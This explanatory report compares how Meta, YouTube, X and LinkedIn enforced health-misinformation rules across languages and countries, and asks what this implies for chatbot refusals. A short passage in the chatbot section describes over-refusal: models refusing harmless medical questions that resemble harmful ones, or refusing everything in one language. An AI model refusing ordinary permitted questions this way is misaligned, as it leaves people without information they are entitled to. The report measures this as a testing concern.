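# Uneven enforcement of health-misinformation rules across countries and languages, and what it suggests for AI refusals

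## Background: how platforms and AI developers enforce rules on health claims

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the large social media companies wrote rules against harmful false claims about health. The written rules applied worldwide, but enforcement could depend on the language of the post. *Left Behind* (2021), a report by the campaign group Avaaz, records that Facebook labelled an English post saying that Kamala Harris had faked her COVID-19 vaccination but left Italian and German posts with the same claim unlabelled. Developers of AI chatbots have since written their own rules, which they enforce largely by training the underlying model to decline certain requests. The platforms' record raises the question of whether a chatbot might also refuse to write a false vaccine claim in English but write it in Italian.

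That depends on why the platform treated the two posts differently and whether the same reason applies to a chatbot. Both questions require defining some terms first.

### What counts as health misinformation

Health misinformation is a false or misleading health claim, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Health disinformation is a type of misinformation in which someone makes or spreads a false health claim in order to mislead.

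Definitions of "misinformation" vary a good deal. The World Health Organization's *Addressing mpox misinformation* uses the term only for claims that are unintentionally false, which excludes disinformation. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Its own definition leaves out intent, on the grounds that intent belongs to the person sharing a claim rather than to the claim, and is very hard to establish once a claim has passed through many hands.

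Leaving intent out suits platforms because their reviewers see a post but not the motive behind it. Chatbot users sometimes state their motive, as when someone asks for ten posts with invented deaths to frighten parents away from the measles vaccine. Refusing that request is sensible. But if someone sincerely asks whether the vaccine causes infertility and the chatbot wrongly says yes, the answer is misinformation that nobody intended. That person needs a correct answer, and a refusal would leave them no better informed.

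Rules against false health claims also need a standard for what counts as false. The National Academies committee compares a claim with the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time". The Society for Public Health Education (SOPHE) uses nearly the same test in *Combating Mis- and Dis-information in Public Health Education* (2026). Under this standard, the same claim can be judged differently as the evidence changes. Early in the pandemic, for example, the consensus was that the coronavirus spread through contact with surfaces, but it shifted to airborne transmission as evidence built up.

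Platforms tend to write their rules around potential harm, which the committee left out of its definition of misinformation. A false but harmless health claim, such as one about vitamin C, may therefore count as misinformation and still be allowed.

### How a platform acts on a post

Platforms mainly act after a post is published, by removing it, labelling it or demoting it (showing it to fewer people). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has publicly described its process, which runs roughly as follows.

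A platform can enforce its rules on a post only after a person or software notices it. In the early years, Facebook's review teams worked from users' reports, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta's *Detecting violations* states that software now finds and removes "the vast majority" of violating content before anyone reports it. That phrase covers all of Meta's rules together, including those on nudity and violence, so it doesn't show how well the software finds false health claims, either overall or in a particular language such as Italian.

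Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate pieces of software. A model predicts whether a post breaks a given rule, and a second system uses that prediction to decide whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. New models often start with low confidence. In such cases reviewers make the final decision, and the model becomes more accurate by learning from thousands of these decisions. Meta says it has over 15,000 reviewers who together cover more than 80 languages, but it does not say alongside these figures how many work in each language.

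Software is much better at recognising a post it has already processed than at interpreting a new one. Meta illustrates this with three images. The first shows a misleading headline about public health, and the second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar along the top. The third looks almost identical, but two small changes of wording make the headline true. A person can tell at a glance which headlines are misleading, but software may delete the true headline if it matches too loosely or miss the screenshot if it matches too strictly. A translated headline would be even harder to match by appearance because almost all the words would be different.

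Meta groups its enforcement actions under "remove, reduce and inform": it can take a post down, limit how many people see it, or attach context such as a warning label. People can appeal certain decisions about their posts if they think Meta made a mistake. Meta's *Promoting Safety and Expression* explains that a few of the hardest cases go to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings bind the company.

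### How a chatbot handles a request

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to what a user types. Developers do much of the enforcement before anyone uses the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the steps for the company's model, Claude. Staff write a usage policy, work with the training teams on what the model should and should not do, and test each new model against the policy before release. In training, the model learns to decline some requests and to discuss sensitive subjects with care instead of refusing to talk about them.

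OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under it, a model should refuse only where required by the "chain of command", which ranks OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on the model, and those above the instructions of users. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, and others are defaults that a business or user may change.

A written rule of this sort describes how a developer intends its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons why OpenAI's released models do not fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text, and no training process covers every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Any of these problems could affect one language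 more than another, so a written worldwide rule is weak evidence of equal treatment by AI models, as it was for platforms.

When a chatbot receives a request, the trained model answers or refuses. A separate program, called a filter, may also block a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter that checks both, for businesses that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. If the filter flags the request, the business's software gets an error code. If it flags the answer, the text is usually missing or cut short, with a marker giving the reason. If the filter breaks down, the request goes through unfiltered. The filter's main categories of harmful content are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. None of these covers false health claims, so a calm paragraph of invented vaccine statistics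 would seem to fall outside all four.

Anthropic uses versions of Claude as filters, each checking for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. These filters can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. The company may also warn a user or close an account after repeated abuse.

### Action rates, refusal rates and gaps

The action rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that a platform removes, labels or demotes. Nobody outside the platform has a complete list of those posts, so researchers work from a sample, often of posts that fact-checkers have rated false.

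The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that a model refuses. Testers write the requests and see every reply, so the difficulty in measuring the rate is deciding which replies count as refusals. A refusal here means that the model declines to produce what the user asked for, with or without an explanation or a correction. For example, a model that responds to a request for an anti-vaccine post by writing a rebuttal has refused. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also instructs its human raters to count replies that look helpful but withhold the core of what the user wanted.

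A model that reads Hindi badly may produce no harmful text in Hindi because it produces nothing usable. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) therefore sorts harmless replies into genuine refusals, replies that decline because of the language, and failures to give a usable answer. A test that lumps these together will make an incompetent model look cautious, and that apparent caution may disappear once the model's Hindi improves.

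A false refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as an ordinary medical question. It typically happens when the request resembles a dangerous one, a pattern that *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) calls "over-refusal". For example, "Why do some people believe that vaccines cause autism?" shares most of its words with a request to argue that vaccines cause autism. Testers need to measure false refusals as well as refusals of harmful requests, because a model that refused everything in Italian would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless to Italians with a question about their medicine.

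The language gap is then a subtraction: the rate in one language minus the rate in another, for the same content. With invented numbers:

- Platform, 100 false posts in each language: action rate of 70% in English − 40% in Italian = a gap of 30 percentage points.
- Chatbot, 100 harmful requests in each language: refusal rate of 95% in English − 90% in Italian = a gap of 5 percentage points.

The difference between the two languages means little unless the content matches. If the English posts were about microchips in vaccines and the Italian ones about garlic as a cure, the 30-point gap might reflect the subject rather than the language. Chatbot testers can match content closely by translating their requests, but platform researchers have to search existing posts for the same claim in both languages.

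A gap of a few percentage points can also mean a large relative difference in how much false content gets through. In the chatbot example, the model writes 5 of the 100 false texts in English and 10 in Italian, so a five-point gap means twice as many false texts for Italian readers.

### Language and country

The effects of language and country are easy to confuse, particularly for Italian, since most people who speak it live in Italy. If a platform leaves up an Italian post but removes an equivalent English post in the United States, its software may have misread the Italian, the company may have had fewer fact-checkers in Italy, or Italian law may have differed. The comparison alone doesn't show which of these factors contributed.

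Other cases can. People in some twenty countries have Spanish as an official language, so the same Spanish sentence can appear in Madrid, where European Union law applies, and in Mexico City, where it does not. Any difference in how a company treats it is a jurisdiction gap: a difference between two countries or states for the same content in the same language. Switzerland offers the reverse. German, French, Italian and Romansh are all national languages there, under one federal law. If a company acts on a false claim in Swiss French and ignores it in Swiss Italian, federal law is not the reason, and the difference is a language gap. (Neither case is perfectly clean. Mexican and Peninsular Spanish differ in vocabulary, and many Swiss people write messages in dialects that are some way from standard German.)

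Language and country can differ even more easily with a chatbot. A person in Chicago can write to it in Italian, for example. The language is evident from the request, but the country depends on the user or the product, and the company may learn it from an internet address or an account setting.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better Spanish training data would help users in both Spain and Mexico. A block that a company applies only in Spain, to comply with a law there, doesn't affect users in Mexico, and the company may intend that difference.

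### When platform history can predict anything about AI

Applying findings about platforms to chatbots is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such arguments. If one thing (the source) resembles another (the target) in known ways, and the source has some further feature, then the target probably, or at least plausibly, has it too. Here platforms are the source, AI systems are the target, and the further feature is a gap in enforcement between languages.

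The number of resemblances between platforms and AI developers is a poor guide to whether findings about one apply to the other. Both write rules for the whole world and rely on software that learns from examples, and many of the best-known companies of each kind are American. But a resemblance can be real and have no bearing on the conclusion. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments are too.

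In most serious accounts of analogy, what matters is the connection between the resemblance and the feature being inferred. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that connection to be causal. Paul Bartha's later, looser account has two conditions. First, there must be a clear link in the source between the known similarities and the feature, which Bartha calls "prior association". Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of link could hold in the target, with no critical difference preventing it, which he calls "potential for generalization".

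The first condition requires identifying the causes of the platform gaps, and the second requires checking whether each cause is also present in AI systems. Suppose that Italian posts stayed up because there were too few Italian-speaking reviewers. A chatbot answers without a reviewer, so that cause alone gives no reason to expect similar gaps in its answers. Suppose instead that the platform's software was trained on too few labelled examples in Italian. A model also learns to refuse from examples, most of which may be in English, so this cause gives the analogy some basis. Even so, a single model handles all the languages, and what it learns in one may carry over to another. If much of it does, that would be a critical difference between platforms and AI systems, and the argument would fail.

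The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Hesse's causal requirement is too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one. By the same reasoning, if platforms had consistently done worst in the languages with the least digital text, that pattern might justify a forecast about chatbots even if no one had explained it.

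Platform history might predict gaps in AI systems, but a forecast of that kind is a reason to run a test, which is how Franklin used one: "Let the experiment be made." According to the encyclopedia, calling a conclusion plausible can mean either that it deserves investigation or that it has a certain probability. Platform history is easily enough to justify checking a chatbot's Italian. Saying that a gap is likely, in which languages and roughly how large, requires knowing what causes the gaps. An AI system may also have gaps with causes that no platform ever had, and more detail about platforms would not reveal those.

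## Who decides that a health claim is false, and where the rule applies

A rule may differ between countries, so treatment can be uneven even before any software or reviewer looks at a post. Meta tried to avoid this during the pandemic by removing the same list of false COVID-19 claims everywhere. It relied on health authorities to judge that the claims were false.

### Meta's three conditions for removal

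Meta adopted its rule on 28 January 2020, two days before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency. In a later request for advice from the Oversight Board, Meta (2022) set out three conditions for removing a health claim:

- There is a public health emergency.
- Leading global health organisations or local health authorities tell Meta that the claim is false.
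- Those organisations or authorities tell Meta that the claim can directly contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm.

Meta looked first to the WHO to decide whether there was an emergency, and deferred to a country's own health authorities only if no WHO risk assessment was available. It relied on the WHO and certain government bodies, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to decide which claims were false. Its "global" standard was therefore based partly on a US agency's conclusions, even for posts in other countries.

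The third condition kept many false claims off the list. Health experts advised Meta to focus on falsehoods about cures, treatment, prevention, access to care, and the location or severity of an outbreak. Meta left up false claims that posed no imminent danger, but outside fact-checkers could rate them, and Meta would then label and usually demote them.

By 2022 the list had grown to about 80 claims. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) cites the claims that nobody has died of COVID-19, that 5G technology transmits it, that vaccines cause magnetism, and that hospitals kill patients to sell their organs. Some entries were much broader, such as the claim that social distancing does not help prevent the spread of the virus.

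Health authorities judged these claims but did not draw up the list. In the correspondence the Board sampled, Meta found claims partly by monitoring its platforms, then sent them to an authority for assessment. In one exchange, Meta asked whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence for the claim and that unfounded fear of heart attacks could lead to refusal. It also mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after vaccination, especially in adolescent boys.

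This procedure could make enforcement uneven across languages in two ways. If a rumour circulated in a language that few of Meta's staff could read, the company might never have sent it to an authority, and it would not have been added to the list. Once "vaccines cause heart attacks" was on the list, a moderator had to tell a false post about heart attacks from a true one about myocarditis, which is harder in a language the moderator knows less well.

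The list also had to change with the evidence. Meta told the Board that it had changed its position on at least two claims, one about the origins of the virus and one about its death rate. But it had not gone back to the health authorities about the remaining claims. The Board recommended defining "false" as false on the best evidence available when Meta last reviewed the policy, and Meta agreed.

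YouTube's 2020 COVID-19 rule gave local health authorities a more prominent place, barring videos that contradicted medical information from them or the WHO. YouTube kept that standard when it reorganised its medical rules in August 2023. Meta's second condition also mentions local authorities, but Meta made one assessment for the whole world. YouTube's wording leaves more room for a video to break the rule in one country but not in another. The wording is less clear about what should happen when a health ministry and the WHO disagree.

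### The argument over local rules

The Oversight Board first raised the question of local conditions in January 2021, in a case from France. A user had posted that hydroxychloroquine, an anti-malarial drug, cured COVID-19 when combined with an antibiotic. Facebook (now Meta) removed the post because it claimed a cure. The Board overturned the decision, partly because people in France could not get the drugs without a prescription, so it was unclear how the post would lead to imminent harm there. The company restored the post but kept the rule. Its experts had advised that people who believe in a cure are less likely to keep their distance or wear masks, a danger that doesn't depend on prescription law.

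In an August 2021 case from Brazil, a state-level medical council had posted that lockdowns were ineffective and that the WHO had condemned them. Meta left the post up and the Board agreed, because the post did not meet the threshold of imminent harm. However, the Board recommended sending such posts to fact-checkers. The dispute was between health bodies, and a professional medical body had written the post, so an instruction to ask local experts would not have been straightforward to follow.

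In mid-2022 Meta asked the Board whether it should keep removing COVID-19 claims or switch to milder measures, such as labels. Meta strongly recommended against separate rules for countries or regions. According to a footnote in the request, Meta expected country-level enforcement to cause over-enforcement where one set of reviewers covers several countries, and under-enforcement because posts spread across borders.

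If Meta banned a claim in Colombia but not in Mexico, and one Spanish-speaking team reviewed posts from both countries, the team might remove Mexican posts by mistake (over-enforcement). A post allowed in Mexico could also reach users in Colombia before anyone stopped it (under-enforcement).

Meta later gave the Board further objections, saying that users would not know which rules applied to a post, that the written policy would become longer and more complex, and that the company lacked the capacity to run such a system.

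The main argument for local rules was that the danger varied widely between countries. By Meta's own figures, 80% of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries. The Board noted that in February 2023 fewer than 5% of people in Haiti and Papua New Guinea had completed a first course of vaccination. One assessment of "imminent physical harm" seems unlikely to fit both groups of countries. A single threshold might suppress debate needlessly in a highly vaccinated country if it were set for Haiti, or leave Haitians exposed if it were set for the vaccinated country.

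The people the Board heard from disagreed about what to do. The Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia argued that if Meta insisted on a single rule, it should be cautious and keep removing harmful claims. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that Meta could not reliably separate fact from opinion and personal experience at its scale, and would stifle legitimate speech. The written comments came mostly from rich countries. The United States and Canada supplied 83 of the 181 and Europe 81, while the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa supplied none. The Board partly made up for this by holding regional discussions, including one for Africa.

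In an April 2023 opinion, the Oversight Board reluctantly accepted the global rule. It said Meta should keep removing the listed claims for as long as the WHO's emergency declaration lasted, but also begin reviewing all of them. The Board thought a more regional approach would better establish the link between a false claim and imminent harm. It complained that Meta had "frustrated" its efforts to reconcile competing views by ruling that approach out, and described the result as a compromise that might not reflect each member's opinion.

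Meta's practical objections are hard to assess from outside. The Board sent the company 50 questions, and Meta only partly answered 10 of them, including requests for figures by region and language. Meta had enforced local health rules before. In June 2019 it removed false claims about the polio vaccine in Pakistan, after deadly attacks on health workers, and that December it began removing nine vaccine hoaxes in Samoa during a measles outbreak. These cases show that local enforcement was possible in an emergency. They don't show that Meta could have done it everywhere at once, because removing nine hoaxes in a country of about 200,000 people is a much smaller job than handling 80 claims under different rules in dozens of countries.

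Local rules also carry a political risk, because if a national authority defines what is false, the government can use that power against its critics. Participants in the Board's discussions on Asia reported that governments had used the threat of misinformation to target the media and silence dissent. Participants in the African discussions named governments and opposition parties as prominent spreaders of false COVID-19 claims. The Board asked Meta to publish how many requests each government makes to review or remove posts under the health rule. A global rule reduces the influence of any single health ministry, but also that of local scientists who have good reason to disagree with the WHO.

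Meta's two reasons in the footnote apply only weakly to chatbots. No team of reviewers covering several countries reads a chatbot's reply before the user does. The reply also goes to one person rather than into a feed that crosses borders, though the user can post it afterwards. An AI developer still has to choose whose judgement of truth to follow, which is harder when national health authorities disagree.

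### Guidance that moderators read in English

A single rule can still work differently across languages if the people who apply it understand it differently. Meta's rule on the 80 claims had exceptions for jokes, political statements such as "COVID mandates don't work", questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?", and some personal stories. A story could stay up only if it was about a specific person identified in the post and made no categorical claim or call to action. Moderators had detailed internal guidance on these distinctions, but only in English.

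In 2023, the Board repeated its recommendation from earlier cases that Meta translate the guidance. Meta refused in its reply, *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. All its reviewers must be fluent in English, and they also receive lists of terms specific to their region. Meta argued that because the guidance changes often, translations would lag behind it and could introduce inconsistent interpretations. The public version of the rules was available in 80 translations.

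Meta's concern about delay is reasonable, especially for a rule that changed during a pandemic. The Board's evidence for translating the guidance is indirect. It cited an independent review of Meta's enforcement in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, which found that moderators' lack of language skills was one cause of over-enforcement in Arabic. That review was not about health claims, and a moderator who misreads an Arabic dialect would still misread it if the guidance were in Arabic. Translation would help most with the exceptions, where a reviewer has to apply a fine distinction written in English to a joke or an anecdote in another language.

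### After the emergency

The WHO ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the Board published its opinion. Meta's first condition no longer held worldwide, so the company dropped the Board's requested review of the 80 claims. It then adopted a limited version of the local approach it had called infeasible. Meta would keep enforcing the COVID-19 rule in countries that still considered the disease a public health emergency, but only when someone alerted it to a violation. Its answer to the Board did not name those countries.

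Meta calls this "escalation-only" enforcement, and still maintained that it could not moderate country by country at scale. The new arrangement deliberately created a jurisdiction gap, because Meta could remove a false claim in a country with a declared emergency and leave the same words up elsewhere. But users in the countries that kept the rule lost the large-scale search for violations that had accompanied it. Enforcement then depends heavily on whether someone in the country notices a post and knows how to bring it to Meta's attention.

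Other platforms withdrew their pandemic rules on different dates. X, then called Twitter, stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy on 23 November 2022, and YouTube retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024. Meta's broader health rules outlasted the emergency, and it continued to remove claims promoting dangerous "miracle cures", such as black salve for cancer. These dates matter for measuring action rates, because a false COVID-19 post that stayed up on X in 2023 may not have broken any rule.

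### The end of fact-checking in the United States

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes, in which users write and rate short notes on posts. Meta kept its rule on removing falsehoods that risk imminent physical harm. The change affected how it treated the much larger group of false claims below that threshold, and only in the United States.

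Under the older system, which continues elsewhere, an independent organisation researches and rates a claim, and Meta labels and demotes posts rated false. Posts by politicians are exempt. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains that under Community Notes, any approved contributor can propose a note with a link to a source, including on a politician's post. Other contributors rate whether the note is helpful, and Meta publishes it only if enough people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is. A published note does not reduce the post's reach or count against its author.

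Agreement among people who usually disagree is a different standard from truth. An accurate note about a vaccine can go unpublished because one group of raters dislikes it. According to a study cited by the Board, users of X, which has a similar system, never saw the accurate notes that contributors had proposed for 74% of misleading posts.

The system also can't identify what the raters disagree about, because it uses only their past ratings. An expert who advised the Board pointed out that in a country with a clear liberal-conservative divide, the ratings might instead split over whether posts contain memes or support a particular football star. The software would then look for agreement across that division, which may have little to do with why people reject a health claim.

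The same Spanish post can now fall under different systems in different countries. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors can add notes to any eligible post visible in the United States, even if its author lives elsewhere, but only users in countries with a full launch can see the notes. A reader in Miami might therefore see a note under a false claim about measles, while a reader in Madrid sees the same claim without one. Meta's fact-checking programme still applies in Spain. Since Community Notes supports Spanish, this difference comes from the country, not the language.

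### Taking Community Notes abroad

In November 2025 the Board agreed to advise Meta on which countries to leave out of a wider rollout. Its opinion, published in March 2026, neither endorsed nor opposed expansion. Meta had given the Board only limited, confidential figures on the American programme, so the Board relied mainly on research about X.

The Oversight Board recommended leaving out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies until Meta could show that it protected contributors' privacy. It also recommended leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, continuing crises or conflicts, or persistent obstacles to internet access, and it advised caution around elections.

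The Board wanted Meta to delay launch wherever it could not adequately represent a country's language groups, since some might have too few raters to get notes published. Raters may also understand the word "helpful" differently once it is translated. Launching in a country with several languages could therefore create a gap between them under a single national policy.

In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta accepted the Board's main recommendation in part, promising to consider the suggested criteria and keep the Board informed. On 9 September it announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, from Mexico to Argentina. People there can sign up as contributors, but during the tests Meta does not publish their notes, and professional fact-checking continues. If Meta becomes confident that the system works, it intends to publish notes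 and move away from fact-checking there. The Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* reports that the company gave no timeline.

The choice of countries drew immediate objections. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies Meta's partners, as arguing that several of the countries have the conditions the Board had warned about. The network cited political detentions in Nicaragua, disinformation networks in El Salvador and Ecuador, and instability in Venezuela. In a statement the day after the announcement, the Oversight Board (2026) agreed that its risk factors "certainly exist" in some of the test countries. The Board had not yet received Meta's first report on the criteria for moving from testing to launch, and it urged the company not to treat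 notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking.

It is unclear from Meta's US figures whether notes could fill that role. The company reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes. Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this is only about one published note for every 28 contributors. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking outlet had debunked.

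That 3% comes from a single outlet's choice of posts and covers every subject, not just health. Professional fact-checking also had large gaps. Meta told the Board in 2022 that its partners never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. A fair comparison would measure how many of the same false health claims each system caught, how quickly, and in which languages, but Meta has not published the data needed to do this. In September 2026 Meta still listed the United States as the only country with a full launch, and it announced no changes for countries outside the Latin American test.

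## How unevenly platforms enforced the rules, and why

Meta applied one list of banned COVID-19 claims worldwide, so if Facebook treated the same claim differently in two languages, the cause was enforcement, not the written rule. Such differences are hard to measure from outside. Platforms publish how many posts they act on, but not how many rule-breaking posts they leave up. They also report individual decisions to a public European Union database, but do not have to state the post's language. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, examined 439 million entries from September 2023 to January 2024 and found that none of the eight platforms it studied had given the language.

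Most of the evidence therefore comes from small samples that outsiders collected by hand.

### Avaaz's sample of Facebook posts

The best-known sample comes from Avaaz's 2021 report, the source of the Kamala Harris example. Avaaz researchers analysed 135 coronavirus posts in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, published between 7 December 2020 and 7 February 2021. They chose posts that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading and that could harm public health. They checked the unlabelled posts every day until 25 February and recorded whether Facebook had added a label or the post had disappeared.

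Facebook took no action on 56% of the non-English posts, compared with 26% of the English posts that US organisations had fact-checked. The share with no action was highest for Italian (69%), followed by French (58%), Portuguese (50%) and Spanish (33%). When Facebook did act, it took an average of 30 days for non-English posts and 24 days for English ones.

Avaaz also reported that Facebook took no action on 50% of the English posts that British and Irish organisations had fact-checked. These posts are in the same language as the American ones, so a real difference between the two groups would suggest that much of the gap came from the country rather than the language. Avaaz concluded that Facebook served the US market much better.

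That conclusion rests on very few posts. The published percentages fit together only if about 8 of the 55 English posts were British or Irish, which means Facebook missed four of them. With a sample that small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 16% and 84%.

### How reliable the figures are

The other figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. If Avaaz had divided its 135 posts equally, each language would have had 27. For a measured rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin of error would then be:

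1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 27) ≈ 0.19, or 19 percentage points either side.

The posts were actually divided less evenly, with 29 in Italian, 26 in French, 15 in Spanish and 10 in Portuguese. The margin of error for Portuguese is about 31 percentage points. The ranking of the four languages is therefore mostly guesswork, and the Spanish result (5 of 15 posts without action) is statistically indistinguishable from the English one.

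The overall gap is more reliable. Facebook missed 45 of the 80 non-English posts and about 12 of the 47 American ones. The difference is 31 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But these margins assume a random sample, and Avaaz's was not random. Avaaz was pressing for EU regulation, and its own staff found the posts. People looking for failures may notice an unlabelled post more readily than a labelled one, especially in a language where they already expect trouble. The posts also covered 23 storylines, which Avaaz did not match across languages, so some of the gap could reflect which claims were popular in Italy. Avaaz also counted missing posts as successes for Facebook, although the people who posted them might have deleted them.

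The figures on delay are the weakest because they rest on only 26 posts, some of them in German, which the main sample left out. Avaaz measured the delay from when a post appeared rather than when a fact-checker rated it, so slower fact-checking outside English could account for some of the six extra days. The researchers also counted only posts that they saw Facebook label during 43 days of monitoring, which excluded any labelled later.

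One bias probably makes Facebook's enforcement look better than it was. The sample included only fact-checked posts, so it missed false posts that no fact-checker had reached. These are likely to be more common in languages with few fact-checkers.

### Three rounds compared

Avaaz did similar counts on two other occasions. Avaaz (2020) covered 104 Facebook posts, including some in Arabic. A follow-up in June 2021, which Euronews' *Social networks still failing to tackle COVID-19 misinformation, report claims* describes, covered 240 items on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube together. The table gives the share of false posts on which the platforms had not acted. (The English counts follow from subtracting the other languages from the totals.)

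| Language | Spring 2020, Facebook | Early 2021, Facebook | June 2021, four platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% (13 of 45) | 29% (16 of 55) | 29% |
| Italian | 68% (13 of 19) | 69% (20 of 29) | 84% |
| Portuguese | 50% (7 of 14) | 50% (5 of 10) | 62% |
| French | 14% (1 of 7) | 58% (15 of 26) | – |
| Spanish | 70% (7 of 10) | 33% (5 of 15) | 20% |
| Arabic | 22% (2 of 9) | – | – |
| German | – | – | 21% |

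Enforcement in Italian was poor every time, so an unlucky sample is unlikely to explain it. Enforcement in French went from better than in English to twice as bad, but the first figure is based on seven posts. Spanish moved in the opposite direction. In the June round, enforcement was better in both Spanish and German than in English, so "non-English" is too broad a category to describe who was badly served.

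The June figures also combine platforms that behaved very differently. YouTube had not acted on 92% of the items, while Instagram had not acted on 7%. If the Italian items were mostly YouTube videos and the German ones mostly Instagram posts, the platforms could account for the gap between the two languages.

In response to the June follow-up, Facebook told Euronews that Avaaz had ignored the 18 million posts the company had removed from Facebook and Instagram under its COVID-19 and vaccine rules, and the 167 million it had labelled. These totals don't rebut the criticism, because the company could have removed 18 million posts and still missed most of the misinformation in Italian.

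### LinkedIn, Bulgaria, the Philippines and South Africa

Avaaz could see only whether a post had a label, so it could not tell whether Facebook had missed an unlabeled post or reviewed it and decided not to act. *Shedding light on LinkedIn's enforcement of health misinformation policies*, a pilot study by the fact-checking group Science Feedback, avoided this problem because the researchers reported every false post they found to LinkedIn. In February and March 2022, they searched the site for "covid vaccine" and found 61 posts with false claims about the vaccines. LinkedIn judged 69% of them compliant with its rules, even though those rules ban content that contradicts public health authorities.

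The pilot provides little evidence about language. Nearly 80% of the posts were in English and about 13 were in French, and Science Feedback itself considered the sample too small to compare the two. Decisions were inconsistent even on identical material. LinkedIn removed one of three posts that shared the same article, which claimed that a German insurer's data revealed vaccine injuries, and kept the other two. When decisions about one article vary this much, researchers need many posts before they can attribute a difference to language.

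The most extreme figure comes from Bulgaria. Bontcheva and Pershan (2021), of the University of Sheffield and the research group EU DisinfoLab, found that 97% of the anti-vaccine posts they collected from Bulgarian Facebook were still up without a fact-check label, despite clearly breaking Facebook's rules. Fact-checkers in other countries had already debunked many of the same stories. Facebook had no fact-checking partner in Bulgaria at the time, so this case tests what happens when one part of the system is missing. Since most Bulgarian speakers live in Bulgaria, the study can't show whether the language or the country mattered more.

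The Sheffield team also worked on France and the Philippines. In an overview of that research, Bontcheva describes a French conspiracy video about COVID-19 that gathered more than 4.5 million views on YouTube, so a widely spoken language did not guarantee action. In the Philippine example, Facebook was gradually adding features to Messenger to slow the spread of false claims, but had not made them available in the Philippines. This looks like a jurisdiction gap, because users writing in English, an official language there, would have lacked the features too.

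*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), a study of YouTube, is a better test of differences between countries. It used automated accounts in three places in the United States and three in South Africa. The accounts ran 48 searches related to COVID-19 over ten days and collected 915,000 results. Nearly 32% of the top-ten results contained misinformation, and the South African accounts received significantly more of it than the American ones.

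English is widely used in both countries, so a language gap is a less likely explanation here than in the European comparisons. But the audit measured which videos ranked highly in YouTube's search, and those rankings depend on what people in each country upload and watch as well as on what YouTube removes.

### What remained visible in 2025

The largest recent measurements come from SIMODS, a project led by Science Feedback that covers France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its researchers gathered millions of posts about health, the war in Ukraine, climate change, migration and national politics from six platforms. They sampled about 500 posts per platform in each country, giving widely viewed posts a proportionally higher chance of selection. Professional fact-checkers then classified the sampled posts. Prevalence is the number of false or misleading posts divided by the combined number of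 false or misleading posts, credible posts and unverifiable posts (mainly opinion).

Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* used posts from March and April 2025 for its first round. In France, prevalence was about 40% on TikTok and 20% on Facebook and X. In Spain it was about 5% on every platform except LinkedIn, and in Poland about 10%. In Slovakia it was about 18% on TikTok and Facebook.

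Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* repeated the exercise in October 2025. The figures for France had barely changed. The prevalence of misinformation on TikTok in Spain had risen to about 17%, and in Slovakia the figures for TikTok, Facebook and YouTube ranged from 17% to 25%. Health was the most common subject, at about 43% of false posts.

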